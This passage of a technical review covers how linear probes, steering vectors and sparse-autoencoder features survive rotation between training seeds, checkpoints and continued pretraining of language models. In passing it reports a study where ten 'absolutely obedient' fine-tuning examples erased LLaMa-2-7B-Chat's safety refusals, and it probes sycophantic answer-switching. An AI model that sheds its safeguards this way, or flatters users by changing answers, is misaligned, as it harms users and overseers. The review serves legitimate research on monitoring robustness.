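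Without a map between the models, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across points in the network. From the output of layer 2 onward, it was negative, which is worse than a constant guess. After one Procrustes rotation for each pair of models at each point, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The size of the rotation R shows how much orientation two models share. In d dimensions, the average cosine between a vector and its rotated copy is

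tr(R)/d = 1 − ‖R − I‖² / (2d)

where I is the identity matrix. Between seeds, ‖R − I‖ averaged 31.99 in 512 dimensions, so the average cosine is less than 0.001. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of seed 1, the distance was 16.81, which gives an average cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees.

| Models compared (Pythia-70m) | Average cosine implied by the rotation | Dictionary score without rotation | Dictionary score with rotation |
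|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run, layer 3 | 0.72 | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Final checkpoints of different seeds, seven points | 0.00 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The two checkpoints share much of their orientation even though the earlier one was saved only 2% of the way through training. The old dictionary still failed on the later checkpoint, but a probe may be more robust. With the margin in the earlier two-dimensional example, a frozen probe would still classify 99.8% of statements correctly after a 44-degree rotation, while a probe moved to a model trained from another seed would perform at chance.

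After rotation, though, the dictionary worked better between finished seeds than between the early and late checkpoints, probably because the model kept learning after step 3,000 and rotating the early activations can't add what it hadn't yet learned. Two finished seeds probably have more of what they represent in common, even though their activation spaces are oriented less alike than those of the two checkpoints. The checkpoint result comes from one pair at one layer, and in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum summary of the work, McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment.

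The distance from the identity can also overstate the change between checkpoints when activations occupy few dimensions. McCann tracked a tiny bracket-matching model with 64 dimensions between steps 30,000 and 58,000. At the input embedding, the old dictionary still scored at least 0.90 without any rotation, but the fitted rotation was nearly as far from the identity as a random one (10.4 vs. 11.3). The model has only a few distinct input tokens, so almost any rotation in the unused dimensions leaves the activations unchanged and fits equally well. This is less of a concern in the middle layers of Pythia-70m, but low-variance directions there could still have made the average cosine between checkpoints too low.

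### Do the seeds share individual features?

The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem, because random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations also scored 0.94 to 0.98 in the bracket-matching model. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct vectors well if their variance lies along the right directions, even if they don't contain the same features.

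A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the correlation between a feature's activity in seed 1 and in another seed averaged 0.01 to 0.08 without rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. So one rotation restores the broad shape of the activation space well, but individual features only partly.

In a separate comparison, McCann trained a dictionary on each model and matched the dictionaries' decoder vectors without rotation. In most layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann takes this as evidence that decoder similarity is a misleading measure of whether features transfer.

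That may be right, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with a random rotation between seeds. If one model's features were randomly rotated copies of another's, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. Perhaps all the dictionaries started from the same random vectors and moved little during training, in which case the agreement would come from the dictionaries' seed and not from the language models. Retraining the dictionaries from different starting vectors would settle whether it does.

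The rotation itself looks random. Its eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. Reordering the coordinates can produce a similar spread, but McCann found that no reordering came closer to R than it would to a random matrix. This agrees with the merging experiments of Theus and colleagues, which also favoured free rotations over reorderings.

McCann also added steering vectors from seed 1 to models from the other seeds without rotating them, and describes the result as inverted steering. In Pythia, however, McCann measured the size of the change in the output distribution but not its direction. The vectors changed the output of the other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of their own model, which does not show that they pushed it the opposite way. A random rotation should make an old vector roughly perpendicular to the new concept direction,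 not opposite to it. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before transferring them to another model, but lists the benefit as a prediction.

### Moving a probe between separately trained models

A dictionary test averages over thousands of directions. Alpman and Altun instead moved probes for single concepts between models, but the models came from different families, so they differed in data, architecture and usually width as well as seed. They fitted each rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences. The table shows results for difference-of-means probes moved between four Qwen and Gemma models.

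| Task | AUROC, target model's own probe | AUROC, moved probe | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (conversations with an assistant) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| XSTest (safe and unsafe requests) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

The corrected cosine compares the moved direction with the target model's own direction, after removing the effects of estimation noise and of fitting the rotation on so few sentences. It would be 1 if the models were exact rotated copies of each other. The low values suggest that separately trained models only partly share the relations between concepts. The moved probes still rank examples well.

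Some of the mismatch is specific to each source model. Alpman and Altun closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500 by averaging the rotated probes from several families.

Probes lose more performance when moved to another model if the concept depends on the model's own behaviour. For sycophancy, the label recorded whether the target model changed its answer to match the user's bias. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic ones. Models often differ in which prompts lead them to change their answers, so even a perfectly rotated probe can predict the source model's behaviour instead of the target's.

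Moving a probe also saves little work if labels are easy to get. A new probe trained on the target model needed at most 4 labelled examples to match the moved one on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500.

Two seeds of one architecture should be an easier case, because they differ only in starting weights and data order. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) comes closer to that case by moving sparse probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same transferred features restored their performance, so the features still carried the information and only the old probe weights were a poor fit.

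### Subliminal learning between checkpoints and seeds

Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, and none of these experiments separates their effects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) does separate them for a behavioural effect, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

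In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, such as dogs, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on those numbers and measured how much more likely it was to name the same animal. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student beat every control for its pair of models, and the typical gap between its probability of naming the animal and its matched control's.

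| What the Pythia teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights helped a preference transfer between models far more than sharing data order did. We would expect this if the starting weights determine a run's coordinates and a preference transfers more easily between models with similar coordinates.

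But subliminal learning is a poor measure of shared coordinates. Preferences also passed between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have different widths, and between Pythia and OLMo. Among the OLMo models, sharing starting weights gave no detectable advantage. Much of the signal in Pythia came from which numbers the teacher used most. When Tang and colleagues replaced the sequences with independent random draws that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

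They also paired teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same run. In 13-by-13 grids of checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000, a statistical model explained about 95% to 98% of the variation. It multiplies a score for the teacher's checkpoint by a score for the student's, with a correction for how close the two are. In Pythia-160M, a teacher from step 85,000 had a larger effect on later students than on a student from its own checkpoint. The effect therefore persists despite drift over tens of thousands of steps, and it depends strongly on which checkpoints serve as teacher and student.

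In a second design, the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference to students from late checkpoints, but teachers from late checkpoints passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000. Drift alone cannot explain this, because the angle between two checkpoints' directions does not depend on which one is the teacher.

Tang and colleagues computed steering vectors as the average change in activations that fine-tuning produced in the teacher. Vectors from Pythia-160M teachers steered six other models less well than they steered Pythia-160M itself. All six had the same starting weights as Pythia-160M, so the result does not show how much worse the vectors would work in a model with different starting weights. These steering tests were the closest they came to comparing a concept direction between checkpoints or testing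 a frozen probe, neither of which they did.

### The missing comparison

No study here measures the same concept, with the same estimator and at the same layer, both between checkpoints and between seeds. The numbers from Pace and colleagues, McCann, and Alpman and Altun are not directly comparable, because they differ in method and model as well as in whether they compare checkpoints or seeds.

Pythia-160M would be a good place to make the comparison, partly because of a mistake in its public "weight-seed" models. These were supposed to have new starting weights and the original data order, but Tang and colleagues found that at step 1 the models' weights had been reset to exactly those of Pythia-160M. Only Adam's running averages still reflected the different weights at step 0. Still, by the end of training, these models were about as far from Pythia-160M in weight space as models trained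 on a different data order.

A retrained copy of Pythia-160M had the same starting weights, data order and version of the training code as the original, but ran on different hardware. Subliminal transfer between the two was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. So using the same seed does not guarantee the same final model, and may not guarantee the same coordinates.

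The released models therefore form a series that shares less and less with the final Pythia-160M. The last two columns give the cosines we would expect for a concept's direction if it depended only on the starting weights, and if it also depended on the later updates.

| Compared with the final Pythia-160M | What they share | Starting weights fix the orientation | Later updates matter too |
|---|---|---|---|
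| Its own late checkpoints | Starting weights and most updates | High | High |
| "Weight-seed" models | Starting weights and data order | High | Lower |
| "Data-seed" models | Starting weights | High | Lower |
| Fully reseeded models | Neither | Near 0 | Near 0 |

For each row, a researcher would fit a difference-of-means direction on the same sentences at the same layer. She would report its cosine with the final model's direction, the noise ceiling, and the AUROCs of frozen, refitted and rotated probes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds at each Pythia size over logarithmically spaced checkpoints, and the same seeds and checkpoints would work here.

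A researcher comparing seeds should use many pairs, because a single frozen probe can score far from 0.5 on an unrelated run by chance. Ten seeds give 45 pairs.

The result would also matter to developers who restart a run from the same starting weights with a different data order. If the "data-seed" cosines were high, they could try their old probes on the new run before collecting new labels. If the cosines were near zero, they would need at least an alignment map.

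## Controlled experiments on continued training and forgetting

Developers often train a finished model further on new data. If the model then does worse on an old task, it may have lost information that the task needs, or its activations may still contain that information in a form that the old readout can't use. Researchers in continual learning, who train networks on a sequence of tasks or datasets, have designed experiments that distinguish between these explanations.

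### Old and new readouts

Let A(s, t) be the accuracy on an old task of a linear readout fitted at checkpoint s and applied to activations from checkpoint t. If the new training takes the model from s to t, then

performance forgetting = A(s, s) − A(s, t)

representation forgetting = A(s, s) − A(t, t)

Suppose a readout is 90% accurate before the new training and 55% accurate after it, while a new readout fitted to the later activations is 86% accurate. Performance forgetting is then 35 points and representation forgetting is 4. The other 31 points come from the old readout's poor fit to the later activations.

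Low representation forgetting shows that the information is still linearly readable, but its direction may have changed. Performance forgetting is not a reliable measure of that change, because the old readout for an easy concept can still work after a large rotation, and a shifted threshold alone can cause high forgetting. Testing whether the direction moved requires comparing the old and new readouts directly, for example by their cosine similarity.

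Researchers usually measure performance forgetting in language models from the model's own answers. Those answers can get worse because the output layer has changed, which would not affect a frozen probe on a middle layer.

### Image classifiers and early language models

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), by Davari and colleagues, defined representation forgetting by this formula and measured it in image classifiers. Murata and colleagues had already studied the idea in a 2020 workshop paper. In one experiment by Davari and colleagues, a ResNet-18 network learned the CIFAR-100 image collection in ten tasks of ten categories each. The table gives its accuracy on the first task.

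| Training | When first learned | After ten tasks, old readout | After ten tasks, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| No protection, network four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Replay of 5 old images per category | 82.7% | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay of 20 old images per category | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Without protection, most of the apparent loss came from the readout. Widening the network improved the new readout by about 6 points but barely changed the old one. With 20 images per category, replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, improved the old readout by about 40 points and the new one by about 11, so it mainly kept the readout and the activations matched to each other.

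Davari and colleagues also probed each block of a ResNet that learned the ten CIFAR-10 categories in two tasks. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64% after it learned the second, while a new readout on the last block lost only 5.7 points. A new readout on the block before it lost 1.1 points. An earlier study by Ramasesh and colleagues had used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare that block's activations before and after the second task, and found a similarity of only 0.31. CKA compares the similarities among images at the two checkpoints and ignores rotations, so a pure rotation would have given 1. Training had therefore rearranged the images' activations relative to one another, yet the old categories remained almost as easy to separate.

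Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, continued the pretraining of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on scientific abstracts in five stages. They then tested the models on two unrelated tasks, the sentiment of tweets and QNLI, a question-answering test. They also continued the pretraining of three vision models on photographs of plants and animals and tested them on everyday objects. Their linear evaluation fits a new readout to fixed activations:

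| Model | Pretraining | Test | Before | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Masked words | Sentiment | 60.05% | 58.05% |
| RoBERTa | Masked words | QNLI | 69.43% | 67.55% |
| BERT | Masked words | Sentiment | 59.85% | 56.70% |
| BERT | Masked words | QNLI | 77.87% | 73.44% |
| BEiT | Masked images | Objects | 52.75% | 52.51% |
| ViT | Image labels | Objects | 91.90% | 48.25% |
| ResNet | Image labels | Objects | 82.50% | 22.01% |

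Cossu and colleagues conclude that models trained to fill in missing parts of their input forget little, while models trained on labels forget a lot. CKA measurements are consistent with this, since the upper layers of ViT and ResNet changed more than those of BEiT. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the label-trained models, because BEiT started at 53% and its score had less room to fall.

Measured forgetting also depends on the test. BERT's QNLI accuracy fell by only 0.4 points after full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, compared with 4.4 points with the linear readout. Fine-tuning can repair damage that a linear readout reveals. Cossu and colleagues trained a new output layer for every test, so their results don't show whether an old probe would have kept working.

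### Spurious forgetting

Work on larger language models has confirmed that much apparent forgetting is a loss of access to abilities the model still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%, and ten examples are far too few to have taught safety from scratch.

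In a controlled fine-tuning experiment, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the first token of the old answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model still had the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the new task, the model answered 96% of the test questions correctly.

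The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so the model's weights must have retained them. But retraining updates the model itself, so this test is easier to pass than one that only fits a linear probe. A probe might not have been able to read the answers from the damaged model's activations.

The largest principal component of the activations shifted early in the new task and again later, but over the whole task the shifts nearly cancelled. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed these shifts. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that a model's adjustment to a task often affects only the first few tokens of its answers. If those tokens are wrong, the rest of the answer can be too, even when the underlying representations are intact.

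Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new facts can hide old ones. In their simplified model, the input vector for each fact combines a part shared by all facts with a part specific to that fact, and α is the shared part's share of the squared length. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state h of any old fact a at a rate of roughly

dh(a)/dt = −α δ

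where δ is the gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their hidden states, averaged over those facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so all the old facts move together. If the new answers come from a different set than the old ones, this common shift favours the new set and the model stops giving the old answers.

In a small transformer, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues split the change in the output scores into an average over facts of the same type and a remainder for each fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

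On its own, such a common shift would only move a probe's threshold, while the slower changes specific to each fact could rotate the direction. With normalisation, however, a large common shift also shrinks the differences between facts, which makes them harder for a probe to detect.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B when Palit and colleagues trained it on documents about new facts, which they call fine-tuning but is close to continued pretraining. The model recovered the old facts during training when the new ones paired invented people with random companies and cities, but not when they paired real products with their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. Most of the loss was therefore reversible, even in the product case, where training alone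 did not reverse it.

### Fast changes in output, slow changes in representation

Enough further training can erase the information itself. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar with several written forms for each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms, but for orders of magnitude more steps they still gave a deleted form almost the same internal representation as a permitted form of the same symbol.

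The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps, but if their signs are random it moves only about η√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes

t = D/η for consistent steps, and t = (D/η)² for random ones.

For learning rates η from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the time until the outputs changed was proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent gradient suppresses the output, while accumulated noise erodes the representation.

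They also trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French text and then on English alone, which is effectively continued pretraining. The model's French writing deteriorated before step 100. Only after that did its internal representations of French sentences and of the same words in random order become more alike, which suggests it was losing the language's structure. Before this change in its representations, the model could relearn French almost at once, but afterwards relearning was much slower. The same experiment with English and Turkish gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned on particular code formats, the decline in output and the change in representations happened on separate timescales only in some cases.

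None of this establishes that directions stay fixed during the slow phase, because a rotation of the whole space would leave these similarities unchanged.

### Continued pretraining on distant text

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied continued pretraining directly. They trained eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly on 40 million tokens of Korean text, and trained some of them on mathematics or code instead. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on old kinds of text:

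| New text | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.043 nats | 0.056 nats | 0.026 nats |
| Code | 0.080 nats | 0.083 nats | 0.181 nats |
| Korean | 0.657 nats | 0.512 nats | 0.626 nats |

Forgetting increased with the share of tokens in the old text that are rare in the new text, which Han and colleagues call vocabulary deficiency. Learning rates and the exact mix of old text varied between runs, so the table gives a ranking rather than precise effects.

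Much of the forgetting came from changes in the output layer, where each token has its own vector. In five settings, freezing the parts of these vectors that received the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of the network prevented only 0.4% to 12.3%.

The cause lies in how training treats absent tokens. The gradient for the output vector of token v is

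(p(v) − 1) h if v is the correct next token, and p(v) h otherwise

where p(v) is the predicted probability and h is the final activation. A token that never appears in the new text gets only the second kind, which always lowers its score. The gradient is tiny, but it points in a consistent direction, and Adam scales it up to a full-sized step. Raising a small constant in Adam's denominator, for the output layer only, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable settings.

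A model can therefore get much worse at predicting English while a probe in its middle layers still works. The damaged output vectors don't fully explain this decline, because editing them after training recovered less than 5% of the loss. The rest of the network may have adapted to them during training.

Han and colleagues measured only the model's predictions, so their results don't separate performance forgetting from representation forgetting. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it defines forgetting as a drop in the correct answer's output score. Comparing old and new readouts before and after each run would take little compute for Pythia and OLMo 2.

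### Learning rate, training length and replay

Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, so developers often raise it again ("re-warm" it) to help the model learn new data. Palit and colleagues cite two earlier studies of continued pretraining, Gupta et al. and Ibrahim et al., in which larger learning rates caused more forgetting. In Palit and colleagues' own small transformer, a higher rate made the temporary collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting was reversible. In Han and colleagues' runs, the smallest Pythia model got 3.1 nats worse on old text at a learning rate of 0.0003, but less than 1.5 nats worse at 0.00003.

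If the scaling that Luo and colleagues found carries over, re-warming is riskier for representations than for outputs, because a tenfold higher learning rate would change the outputs ten times sooner but erode the representations a hundred times sooner. Weight decay can also speed up the erosion by pulling weights away from their pretrained values within about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. This is about 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Explicitly pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the erosion.

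The effect of longer training depends on which parts of the model are trainable. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on word inflection in seven languages, one after another, and measured how far its final activations moved on mathematics problems. When Wu trained a single set of LoRA weights, the average movement grew from 46% of the activations' length after one language to 97% after seven. When Wu updated only a lookup table for short token sequences, the average movement stayed at about 25%, because successive changes largely cancelled out.

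Even the larger movement did not make the model worse at predicting solutions to the mathematics problems. In fact, its loss on them fell by 0.10 nats. An exact identity explains how this can happen. If e is the change in an activation, the score of a frozen linear readout w changes by

w·e

so any movement at a right angle to w has no effect. Forgetting of a language was closely related to movement on that language's own examples since the model had learned it (a rank correlation of 0.85), but not to movement on general text. Someone who maintains a harmfulness probe should therefore measure drift on harmful and harmless prompts, along the probe's own direction. Wu's main results come from a single training run.

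Replay is still the standard defence against forgetting in continued pretraining, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). Han and colleagues combined replay with their change to Adam and removed 79.8% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on Korean. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found that more than 60% of the connections in GPT-2 Small's circuits for earlier facts changed during continued pretraining, and that replaying some of the old text reactivated parts of those circuits. Replay could therefore preserve an ability without preserving the exact circuit behind it. When old data is unavailable, freezing some layers can help. Zheng and colleagues kept the lower layers fixed during fine-tuning and raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the best other method reached 22%.

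These experiments are small compared with commercial updates. Han and colleagues used 40 million tokens, 0.04% of the 100 billion in Olmo 3's mid-training stage, so their results provide little evidence about how representations change over a long continued pretraining run.

### Drift feature by feature

An average over the whole activation space can hide the loss of a single concept. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier after one task and used it unchanged after later tasks. If a feature stopped being active, they tried to restore it with a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, then to predict it with a new classifier. They counted it as lost only if both failed.

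The map restored many features, and nearly all of them for one training method on a set of 40 image categories. But Filus and colleagues fitted the map on images from the old task and did not restrict it to rotations, so the restored features had not necessarily moved together. They also set a low threshold, counting a feature as still predictable if its F1 score was above zero.

Other researchers use a frozen dictionary to limit drift during training. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B on a series of tasks with LoRA. For each feature i, they measured

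dᵢ = average of |fᵢ(current model) − fᵢ(reference model)|

over the tokens of a chosen set of texts, where f is the feature's activation. The training loss penalises this drift when it exceeds a limit in features to be preserved. It also penalises too little drift in features that the new task uses, so the model can't satisfy the penalty by learning nothing.

One version of feature protection stores 200 sequences from each old task and protects every feature on them. Another stores only a 197-kilobyte list of each task's relevant features. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that protects important weights, needed 6.5 gigabytes per task. It also restricted the features of other tasks almost as much as those it was meant to protect. The ratio of the two was 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.43 to 0.61 for feature protection.

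Because the dictionary is frozen, a rotation can weaken a feature, and so raise dᵢ, even when no information is lost. Penalising dᵢ should therefore help keep old directions usable, at least for concepts the dictionary captures. It would be easy to test whether frozen probes keep working longer in models trained this way.

*SAE-FD* (2026) separately penalises changes in the direction of the whole feature vector and changes in the size of its active features. The version by Ning and colleagues that stores old sequences matched or exceeded SAE-FD's results with about a third of the computation per step. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) restricts movement only along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, but its results were mixed for networks trained from scratch.

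*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead limits changes within the strongest directions of each weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on other subjects from 54.1 to 52.7, while the restricted version lowered it to 53.4. Concept directions can still shift when weight directions are stable, because small changes in many layers can add up.

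Some features may need little protection from further training. *SAEPO* (2026) applied a frozen dictionary from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000. A feature for something rare, such as deception, might not be in that group, so it could change completely without affecting these percentages.

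## Code, mathematics and domain-adapted descendants of base models

Many developers have taken a finished base model, pretrained it further on code, mathematics or medical text, and released the result. Each base model and its descendant form a natural experiment in continued pretraining. The main examples below used between 47 billion and 5.5 trillion extra tokens, while most of Han and colleagues' controlled runs used 40 million. Researchers can download both models and compare a concept's direction in each, but very few seem to have done so.

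### Five lineages

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) describes how Meta turned Llama 2 into a family of code models. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes further training of Code Llama on mathematics, which gives a chain of three models. Alibaba's Qwen team made two specialists from Qwen2.5, a code model described in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) and a mathematics model described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024). *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou et al., 2023) describes training Llama 2 on medical papers.

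The last column of the table includes the base of the rotary position encoding (RoPE), a constant that affects how attention heads measure the distance between tokens.

| Base model and descendant | Tokens added | Data mix | Peak learning rate | Tokens and position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Code Llama | 500 billion (1 trillion for 70B), plus a long-context stage | 85% code, 8% text about code, 7% general text | 0.0003 for 13B, 0.00015 for 34B and 70B | Four new tokens for infilling, RoPE base raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
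| Code Llama to Llemma | 200 billion for 7B, 50 billion for 34B | 95% mathematical text and code, 3% general code, 2% general text | 0.0001 for 7B, 0.00005 for 34B | RoPE base back to 10,000 for 7B only |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 trillion | 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics | Not given | New tokens for infilling and file names, RoPE base raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math | Corpus of over 1 trillion | Mathematical web pages, books, code and synthetic problems | Not given | No change described |
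| Llama 2 to Meditron | 47 billion | 99% medical, 1% general text | 0.0003 for 7B, 0.00015 for 70B | New tokens for citations, figures and formulas |

The pretraining sections of the two Qwen reports give no learning rate. The 200 billion tokens for Llemma 7B seem to be the planned total. Azerbayev and colleagues stopped training at step 42,000 of 48,000 because of numerical errors. At 4 million tokens per step, the completed training used closer to 170 billion tokens.

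A descendant doesn't always start from the released base model. Yang and colleagues started Qwen2-Math from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2. They say that Qwen2.5-Math started from the Qwen2.5 base models but don't specify which checkpoints.

A base model may already have been trained on data from the new domain. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), Qwen2.5's pretraining data included data from the Math and Coder projects. Further training on such data mainly changes its proportion in the training mix, so concept directions might move less than they do between Llama 2 and Code Llama.

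### How each change could move activations

Weights can move farther when a model trains for more steps at a high learning rate. Code Llama 70B and Meditron-70B started from the same model and had the same peak learning rate, but their token counts and batch sizes imply about 250,000 steps for Code Llama and 22,000 for Meditron. With Adam, Code Llama's weights could move about eleven times as far. Rozière and colleagues got their best results for Code Llama by keeping Llama 2's original learning rate, although developers usually lower the rate for further training.

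The learning rate varies widely even among medical models. *PMC-LLaMA* (2023) reports a rate of 0.00002 for a medical descendant of the original LLaMA, a fifteenth of Meditron 7B's. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) lists 75 billion tokens for PMC-LLaMA, so it was trained on more medical text than Meditron 7B. Comparing the two lineages could suggest how much the learning rate matters, though their base models and batch sizes also differ.

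Changing the RoPE base alters a model's activations even before any weight changes. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair i of the token at position n by the angle

n · B^(−2i/d)

where B is the base and d is the number of coordinates. With 128 coordinates, pair 32 turns by 0.01 radians per token when B is 10,000 and by 0.001 when B is 1,000,000. For two tokens 100 positions apart, the difference in angle shrinks from 57 degrees to 6. Attention scores depend on these angles, so heads may draw on different tokens and add different vectors to the residual stream. At a distance of ten tokens, the difference in this pair shrinks only from 6 degrees to 0.6, so short test sentences reduce the problem.

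Llemma 7B could help test whether changing the RoPE base shifts concept directions. It was trained from Code Llama, which was trained from Llama 2, but it has the same RoPE base as Llama 2 and Code Llama does not. If a direction in Llemma 7B were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's is, the position encoding would be a likely cause, because Llemma's additional training would otherwise probably move the direction farther from Llama 2's. A simpler test is to change the base in Llama 2 without training it and refit the direction.

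New special tokens matter less, because a sentence without them still splits into the same tokens. A descendant with a new vocabulary for another language would be harder to compare, since the last token of a sentence might be a different piece of a word.

Infilling changes the training task. Code Llama 7B was trained to predict most documents with the middle last and the beginning and end in either order before it. The activation at the end of a passage might therefore come to carry different information.

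### A direct test with steering vectors

No published work seems to compare truth, sentiment or harmfulness directions in a base model with those in a descendant pretrained further on a new domain, either by measuring cosine similarity or by testing a frozen probe on both models. The closest direct measurement is of steering vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze each model and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. They then inserted one model's vectors into another. In the table, 1 means that the vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own, and 0 means that they didn't help.

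| Vectors from | Inserted into | 1.5B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions are largely preserved. That seems too strong for the mathematics models, which got only about a third of the possible gain from Qwen2.5's vectors. But drift may not explain the whole shortfall, because vectors from a second training run on the same model might also give less than the full gain. The table doesn't include that baseline.

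The vectors aren't concept directions either. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt gave about 75% of that vector's gain. Some of the transfer between models could therefore come from a shared tendency to open answers in a certain way, which would be weak evidence of how either model represents mathematics.

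### Code-correctness directions

A direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones would be an obvious one to track through code training. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) fitted such directions in Mistral-7B-Instruct, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and OpenCoder-8B-Instruct. Three of these are code models, but none is paired with the base model it descends from. They also fitted the directions separately in each model, so the study doesn't show whether code training moves them.

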